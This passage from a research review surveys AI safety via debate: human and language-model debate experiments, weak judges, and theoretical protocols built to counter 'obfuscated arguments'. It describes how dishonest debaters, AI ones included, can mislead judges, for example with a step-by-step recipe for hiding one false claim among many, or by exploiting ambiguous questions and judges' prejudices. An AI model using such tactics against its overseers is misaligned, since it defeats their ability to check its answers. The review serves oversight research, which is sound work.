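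After the rebuttals, judges with arguments were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid off for anyone less than 75 percent sure. Judges abstained about a fifth of the time under the new bonuses, and wrong answers fell to between 13 and 14 percent, with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in either version.

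Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale, both sides averaged above 7, and at least 85 percent of the rebuttals clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. The questions may have been part of the problem. Some had one right answer and one plainly false one, so the honest writer could point to facts in the text. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where the wrong answer was only less complete, and debate can't be expected to settle a question when both answers are defensible.

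### Hidden stories and certified quotations

In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, at the same university, the judge saw only the certified quotations that the debaters revealed from the hidden story. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. The study used the harder QuALITY questions, which most people had got wrong when given 45 seconds with the text.

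Each debater wrote up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. In consultancy, the adviser had twice the space, so that a round contained as much text as in a debate. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0, and one who says 50–50 at the start scores −1. Giving the correct answer 90 percent after continuing twice scores about −0.25. The logarithm makes it best to report one's honest probability, because confident mistakes cost a great deal. The charge for length is there because a debate without limit could end up revealing the whole story. Debaters were scored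 on the probability the judge gave their answer, with no charge for length, because otherwise a debater who expected to lose would have a reason to lose quickly.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
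| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates were 68 percent as long as consultancies, used 61 percent as much quoted text, and revealed an average of 3.5 percent of the story. Human debate was also the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping.

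Quotations alone don't explain debate's advantage, since human consultants revealed slightly more new text per round than the two debaters did together, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with evidence. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

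The researchers also examined every mistaken verdict in the human sessions, some of which had several causes. In 52 percent of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46 percent of the mistakes, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38 percent. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. The researchers concluded that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. But there were only about two dozen mistakes in each format. The researchers also recognized that more skilled debaters would be better at defending wrong answers, and their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger system would find.

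When GPT-4, then a leading language model, argued in place of people, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35 percent of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3 percent for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. The researchers thought that the model might lack the skill to argue or deceive as well as people, or that their prompts had not brought it out. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

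Michael and colleagues admit that they did not control the comparison perfectly. They collected sessions from February to August 2023, but only developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of debaters changed during that time. The significance test also treated the sessions as independent, although many shared a story or a question. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small distortion could make the result non-significant. Another weakness is that six of the participants were running the study.

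### People and AI models who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favor either answer before the debate. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about judges who did, and Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in five experiments with 507 people. Carro's team wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said whether they believed a general claim, such as that humans have developed supersonic aircraft. Their answers split them into two groups of similar size, one right and one wrong. They then chose between two more specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it supported research on them and concluded they were not viable. They also rated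 their confidence from 0 to 100.

Next, each participant read one debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific claims. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The participant then chose between the claims again. In consultancy, the participant questioned a single copy instead.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). About 21 percent switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and 4 percent switched from right to wrong. Most of the improvement came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent. Among the 80 people in consultancy, who talked to a single persuasive adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

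The comparison between the two conditions is weaker evidence than the before-and-after result. The debate group started ten points lower than the other group, which left it more room to improve. It finished about nine points higher, but that gap could arise by chance in groups of this size. The researchers also tested another 89 people to see whether the correction carried over to a different claim about the same technology. Accuracy afterwards was 58.4 percent, which was not significantly above chance.

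The researchers also combined the individual verdicts of people who had read the same debate, in groups of three. When they weighted the votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve on the answers people had given just after reading it.

The other half of the study used AI models as judges. Without any instruction to hold a particular belief, most of them already knew the answers:

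| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and the drop for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to how judges changed, but every AI judge in the table except Gemma still ended up far more accurate than the people.

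To make the conditions more alike, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to take on a true or false general belief. Results again differed between models: averaged over both beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3 to 50.8. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. But the instructions asked the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if it heard strong reasons, so a judge that stuck to its view may just have been following the first part.

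The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been too close in ability to the debater, and Gemma too weak to evaluate its arguments. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment did not vary knowledge and ability separately. The result is a reason not to assume that AI judges respond to debates as people do, which matters because most plans for debate training rely on AI judges.

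### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their result differed from the two earlier ones on the same collection of stories. First, their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal, whereas the writers in 2022 never had to defend what they wrote. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges could not read the story. The earlier judges could, and might have learned more by skimming it than from arguments they had reason to distrust.

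The comparison conditions also differed. In 2022, the judges without arguments had the story and the quotations that the writers had chosen, so the experiments measured what arguments add to good evidence. Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat. If the 2022 experiments had compared debate with the story alone, they would have shown a gain of almost four points on the half of the questions described above, but the gain would have come from the quotations.

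The 2026 experiment suggests that debates can help without being long or letting the judge ask questions. Its readers improved after short debates with a fixed number of turns, even though they could not ask questions and had no text to consult. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had already found that debates between language models helped human judges who could not read the story being debated. What the judge can read therefore looks like the most important of the three differences, although none of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

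The physics debates fit this pattern less easily. Those judges also knew less than the debaters, and the better judges could ask questions and take an hour, but free-text debate still failed. A certified quotation can settle what a story says, but the physics debaters had no equivalent. They disagreed about how to reason from facts that both sides could state, and a dishonest debater could use ambiguous wording to avoid being caught. The OpenAI team was also trying to find and produce failures, while the later experimenters measured average results on questions they hadn't chosen to make the debate rules fail.

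### Better than a baseline, or reliably right

In an online discussion of a later debate protocol, Barnes objected to the standard most of these experiments use, which is to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Meeting it takes a large sample, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. She would rather see experiments use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and test whether they get the correct answer with very high reliability.

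Irving replied that getting the design right was key to learning from more human experiments. He agreed about the high standard, and said he had recently told a colleague that it set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. So two of the people who ran the physics debates still favored a high standard years later.

The later experimenters also considered absolute accuracy. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described the usual test, known as sandwiching, which measures whether a method can raise non-experts to expert performance. By that test, the 84 percent accuracy in his 2023 study was 8.5 points short of the 92.5 percent that he and his colleagues estimated as the best possible score, given the ambiguous and faulty questions in the collection. Two of their judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. One of the two, who writes online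 as phone spinning, guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90 percent overall, but noted that flaws in the questions would then start to limit what anyone could measure. An experiment on reliability would therefore need questions with fewer flaws.

Barnes's standard is more relevant to training. Training tends to find a judge's mistakes, so a judge who is right 84 percent of the time on average provides little reassurance if the other 16 percent of cases are easy to find. The 2026 result shows how much the two standards can differ. Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but they were still wrong 42 percent of the time.

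A baseline is still necessary, because high accuracy may have little to do with debate. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash would have passed OpenAI's 90 percent target without reading any arguments. A convincing experiment would need questions that judges usually get wrong on their own but almost always answer correctly after a debate.

Human debaters are an imperfect substitute for more capable AI systems. If people can find a way to win dishonestly under some set of rules, an AI system presumably can too, so human experiments are good at ruling out bad rules. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect to get strong assurance from people failing to break a set of rules. She hoped for arguments that a rule excludes whole classes of dishonest strategy.

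## Obfuscated arguments and the theory built to answer them

The physics debates at OpenAI ended with a problem that no rule change had fixed. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few steps are wrong, and neither knows which. Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might take more computation than real debaters have. The new observation was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, which suggested a fairly general way to cheat.

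### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two secret primes. Suppose Bob, who is honest, says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself. He can show this with a primality test, a fast way to check whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and he can prove that the test is reliable. Alice says that the number has no such factors. She picks a number X and claims both that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger.

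Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number by repeating the question with different values of X, halving the range each time until he reached the smaller factor after about a thousand questions. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers. In the prime-counting debate of 2018, by contrast, Bob could always identify which half was wrong because the theory gave him unlimited computing power.

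Checking steps at random works badly in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 10 finds it 1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding it takes 950 checks, almost as much work as checking every step.

Barnes and Christiano call the RSA example simplistic and don't believe it would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than checking the proof of a primality test. If nobody finds a mistake in his proof, it probably has none, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor even if one exists. The physics questions had no such obvious difference, and the team found it could build obfuscated arguments for all of them.

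The recipe starts with an answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then does the same for each part of that argument. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

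In formal logic, the recipe can hide exactly one false claim. Suppose Alice must defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true and that nobody present can settle. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again using another undecided statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

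### Why the judge cannot tell the cases apart

Honest arguments can also be this long and fragile, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments could reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments about their physics questions, each with around 30 claims even though less than half of the argument was written out. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or only 96 percent likely. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

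Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater vouches for the whole argument and the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge sides with the debater who made the argument, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge sides with the doubter, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by claiming it has a mistake.

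An expert may sense that an argument is wrong without being able to justify this to a layperson. For example, a debater who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but that feeling comes from experience and has no short proof. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in its examples. It showed that people can produce obfuscated arguments, but not how often a capable opponent would fail to answer them.

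The finding greatly reduces what theory can promise. The PSPACE theorem and its extension to NEXP both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy and supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it with the help of coin flips. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if there is a randomized polynomial-time checker such that

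- when the answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length makes the checker accept with probability above 2/3;
- when the answer is no, every such proof makes it accept with probability below 1/3.

MA is like NP, except that the checker may flip coins and is sometimes wrong. In both, the whole proof must be short enough to write down. The PSPACE result had seemed to free debate from this limit.

If the debaters can write out their complete arguments, a simpler method than debate may be enough. Barnes and Christiano note that a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step of both sides' proofs. This would handle arguments too long for a person to check, but only if they are short compared with the computation used in training. The two researchers believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that short. Experts are often right to be 90 percent sure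 of something even when they cannot write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

### Writing everything down

The first theoretical reply kept within this limit and greatly reduced the human labor needed to reach it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and the AI system's task as a program of T steps that may consult the oracle. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those questions take up human time.

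The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the program, including her predictions of what people would answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking people at most one question.

An obfuscated argument fails here because Alice has written out every step. Bob runs the program himself, compares the two versions and points to a step that differs. Under the theorem, the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, on the order of T log T steps for a task of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the program is.

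A second theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers questions that people disagree about. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75 percent of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to her figure. The protocol also addresses the rigged coin flips that worried the inventors of debate in 2018. At every random step, Alice and Bob each supply a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the outcome.

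This version needs an extra assumption, because many small errors in predicting people's answers could add up to a wrong result. Changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most ε must change the probability of the program's final answer by at most Kε, for some constant K. The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human answers grows with K² instead of T. Even with K = 1, though, the numbers printed in the protocol require roughly 20 million human answers for one disputed step. The researchers also checked this theorem in the proof language Lean, with somewhat different constants.

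In a further version, Alice proposes the plan or solution herself and then defends it. This version covers problems in NP and MA with human judgment added, so it reaches but does not exceed the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. *Debate is efficient with your time* showed in 2026 that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. For a calculation with a million logic gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob uses 20 bits to name a faulty one, and the judge reads those bits plus the gate's output and two inputs, 23 bits in total. The main theorem extends this saving to all of PSPACE, but it again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address obfuscation.

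The remaining difficulty is the length of what Alice has to write. A follow-up essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may solve a problem quickly, but a solution that people could follow step by step might be as long as the training data. Recursion would shorten the argument if it worked. If the model takes 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge, a full transcript has a million steps, but a debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2,000. But the obfuscation problem returns if Alice's steps include questions that neither debater can answer.

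The essay considers letting Bob test Alice with problems he has already solved. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no, he reveals the factor to prove her wrong. For this to work, Bob must be able to create problems along with their solutions, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. The essay gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, for which producing a solved problem is as hard as solving one. In the discussion, a reader objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know," and the reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to make the protocol work.

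### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task than the earlier recursive games, in which he had to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each combination of them is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge decides whether the last one is true.

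Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being false. This implies that Alice's main claim is false, and she has little to attack, because she knows no more than Bob about any single subclaim. The researchers compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bugs in a complicated program but can tell that it probably has some, and can ask the programmer for tests before approving it.

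Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In each round, his error is the difference between his earlier estimate of the disputed claim and what his new probabilities imply about it. In the last round, it is the difference between his estimate and the human verdict. If Bob lies about a true claim, he must eventually contradict his earlier estimate or have his estimate compared with the human verdict. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest Alice then gains more than she lost earlier. She also gets a small initial reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

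The main theorem has two parts. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, has an expected payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. Against any strategy of Alice's, on the other hand, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

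where η is an error term that a larger Bob can make as small as desired. So an Alice who is right 80 percent of the time gets at most about 80 percent of what honesty would guarantee her. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if the number of subclaims per round, q, stays small. His cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), which already exceeds a billion with ten subclaims.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posted the first version in June 2025. Its definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 uses their definition.

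### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. In the revised definition, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means the argument can tolerate mistakes.

Suppose a claim counts as established if most of 99 published studies support it. If Alice says 66 do, the conclusion is false only if at least 17 of those 66 don't really support it. A few random checks would very likely find one of the 17. If she says 50 do, a single bad study overturns the result. A mathematical proof is even more fragile, because every step has to be right.

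| Alice's argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that 10 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | about 4 | 96% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 50 | 20% |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1,000 | 1% |

Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument that stays correct unless it has many flaws. Their report also asked for a way to distinguish a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate turns the remark into a theorem but doesn't provide a way to make that distinction. If both arguments are unstable, Bob can defeat both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because stability affects whether Alice can win with the truth, while an honest Bob can defeat a false claim without it. They suggest requiring machine-checked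 proofs for precise subjects such as mathematics and using debate for fuzzier claims. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments that a model could find.

The guarantee has two other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict on any particular one. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply, so Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways.

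### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits for the same class of stable arguments. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive her argument is, and Alice loses if its ρ exceeds an agreed threshold. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

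If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she lied about must together be enough to change it. Bob chooses his weights so that any such group has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing his pick. Over d levels, he therefore catches her with probability at least

1 / ρ^d

whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, and 300 separate debates would expose a false answer more than 99 percent of the time. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. An honest Alice who can break the problem down in a stable way and answer every part wins every debate. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for each side regardless of what the other does, which the researchers expect to make training much more stable.

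Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better on a given argument. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions, even with an honest Bob who sees the whole argument. They therefore call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning it is close to the best possible for each individual argument. For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, better debate rules alone won't remove the need to check a large share of the steps.

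Li and colleagues see two possible ways around this barrier. A protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol does not use. Or it might use information about human judgment beyond the answers people give, as classical results on interactive proofs use the code of the program they verify. They consider it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, though a weaker assumption about how people judge might be enough.

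Bob's job is now easy because he only needs to know how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. He is closer to an auditor drawing a sample than to a debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove him in some cases. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The objection about truthfulness is partly unfair, since debate protocols try to make honesty the winning strategy instead of assuming it, but equal ability is a real requirement. In their alternative, one model proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks the proof. If the answer would stay the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong, the most efficient version needs on the order of 1/ε checks. The method only works for tasks that someone can specify precisely enough to write out as a program in advance.

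### Learning to give the right answer

All these protocols show how a judge could verify an answer, but debate is also meant to teach a model which answers are right. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theorists had largely ignored this second purpose. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly in raw computation, and think a system that appears to solve very hard problems has more likely learned regularities in the problems the world presents. This fits the older worry about experts who know things from experience that they can't spell out.

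In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, one debater proposes an answer and defends it, the other responds, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's rule, only a set of rules that contains it, and they never see the correct answers. The goal is to propose as few wrong answers as possible. For debaters who cooperate, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, which exactly equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee.

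Competing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones, partly because of how they are scored. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and has unbeatable arguments, so the responder loses every round whatever it does. Always agreeing therefore minimizes worst-case losses as well as any other strategy. In one small example, this lets a wrong first answer stand forever with probability 1/4. Scoring the responder on regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, reduces the expected number of mistakes in that example to at most 1.5. But in another example, competing debaters who minimize regret can still get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

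The new examples show that a judge's verdicts can contain more information than competing debaters draw out of them. They don't make cooperation a safe replacement for competition. The cooperating debaters have the goal of finding the truth, and a supervisor can't directly reward that without being told the correct answers, so the 2018 worry about collusion still applies.

The finding about unreliable judges is more troubling, because even a small rate of wrong verdicts can produce a much larger rate of wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the debate learning dimension. In ordinary online learning with a learnable class of rules and occasional wrong labels, by contrast, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels.

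### Real judges and trained debaters

In the verification theorems, the judge is an oracle that gives each question a fixed answer, or fixed odds of an answer, and those answers define the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* left open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. In the instance-optimal protocol, if one lost debate is enough to reject Alice, a judge who errs independently 1 percent of the time would reject an honest Alice in about 95 percent of 300-debate series. Allowing her some losses helps only if the judge is accurate. If the judge erred 16 percent of the time, like the judges who read debates between people in the New York University study, Alice would lose 16 percent of her debates when honest and perhaps only 17 percent when lying.

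Judges should have a lower error rate, perhaps much lower, on the simple claims at the end of a debate than on whole questions. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If most people share a misconception, asking more people or rewording the question will seem to confirm it. Alice also writes the subclaims and can phrase them to suit the judge's prejudices. No theorem yet covers a judge who makes systematic mistakes of this kind while the debaters learn to exploit them.

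The debaters in the theorems also differ from models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network step by step toward higher reward. The proof for prover-estimator debate uses a form of gradient descent to construct Bob, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it, because each step needs the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not that training would find him or that he would keep up as Alice changes. To improve the odds, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

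They also suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, because the theorem limits the payoff a dishonest Alice can get. But that limit holds only if Bob's strategy is nearly the best reply to hers. A poorly trained Bob would miss her lies, and her payoff could be as high as if she had been honest.

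## Language models arguing before weaker judges

Experiments with human debaters are slow, and in 2023 GPT-4 argued too poorly to replace them. Within a year, researchers found ways to get better arguments out of existing models, and with other models as judges they could run thousands of debates. They wanted to know whether a debate helps a weak judge recognize the right answer, because otherwise the verdicts would not be worth training on. They did not use the verdicts to update any model's weights.

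### Persuasive debaters and hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) followed the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in hiding the QuALITY stories from the judge and certifying quotations from them. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round. A consultant had 300 words per round. The researchers used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, which should have removed most of the flawed ones.

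To make the debaters more persuasive, researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of its argument for each turn. A model that had not seen the story being debated then picked the most convincing one. The selection required no answer key.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76 percent after a debate, 54 percent after consultancy and 48 percent with no help. For human judges, the figures were 88, 78 and 60 percent. These accuracy levels are dated, since the models of 2026 are far stronger. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who only read a finished debate, so questioning probably doesn't explain why the 2023 study succeeded where those of 2022 had failed. Human judges were also fairly good at knowing when to trust their verdicts. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75 percent confident on about two thirds of the questions,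 and they got 94 percent of those right.

The model judge scored low in consultancy because it usually believed the consultant, about 90 percent of the time according to Julian Michael in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When consultants defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions, such a judge can hardly do better than chance. For example, a judge that accepts 94 percent of the true answers and 86 percent of the false ones is right 54 percent of the time. The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore reflects the judge's tendency to believe the consultant as well as the value of an opponent.

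In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and had them debate one another. They rated the debaters' persuasiveness with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When two copies of the same debater argued, the judge's verdicts were more accurate if that debater was more persuasive. But more persuasive consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, led the judge to more wrong answers.

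The 2018 proposal depends on the pattern found in debate, because training would reward persuasiveness. But choosing the best of 16 attempts selects for persuasiveness only mildly compared with training. The model a debater used was the best predictor of its rating, and stronger debaters also made fewer false quotations, so part of the trend may reflect better models doing the task better.

It is also unclear how much the arguing itself contributed. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they added arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, so on balance the arguments helped the dishonest side. The version with only quotations resembles the 2018 pixel game, in which each side chose true evidence and could not lie about it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different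 story in which its answer was correct.

### When the judge sees what the debaters see

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They took 128 questions, each with two possible answers, from each of nine collections. Three collections came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general academic knowledge and common misconceptions. The last had college-level questions with images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

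The researchers compared six procedures, which they call protocols:

- **Direct answering:** the judge answers alone, without the article if there is one.
- **Direct answering with the article:** the judge reads the article and answers alone.
- **Consultancy:** the usual version, with an assigned answer.
- **Debate:** also with assigned answers.
- **Open consultancy:** the adviser argues for the answer it would give itself.
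- **Open debate:** one debater argues for the answer it would give itself, and the other has to oppose it.

Debate beat consultancy with and without hidden articles, but it did much less well against direct answering. When there was a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than alone, but all four did best when they could just read the article. When there was no article, the result depended on the judge:

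| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the middle two rows, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Those rows show a small benefit from debate or none, and one p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence.

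The researchers also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the other side's argument, as the 2018 theory says it should, but the judge failed to use it. This is worrying for the 2018 proposal because the honest debater refuted the lie and still lost. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited that.

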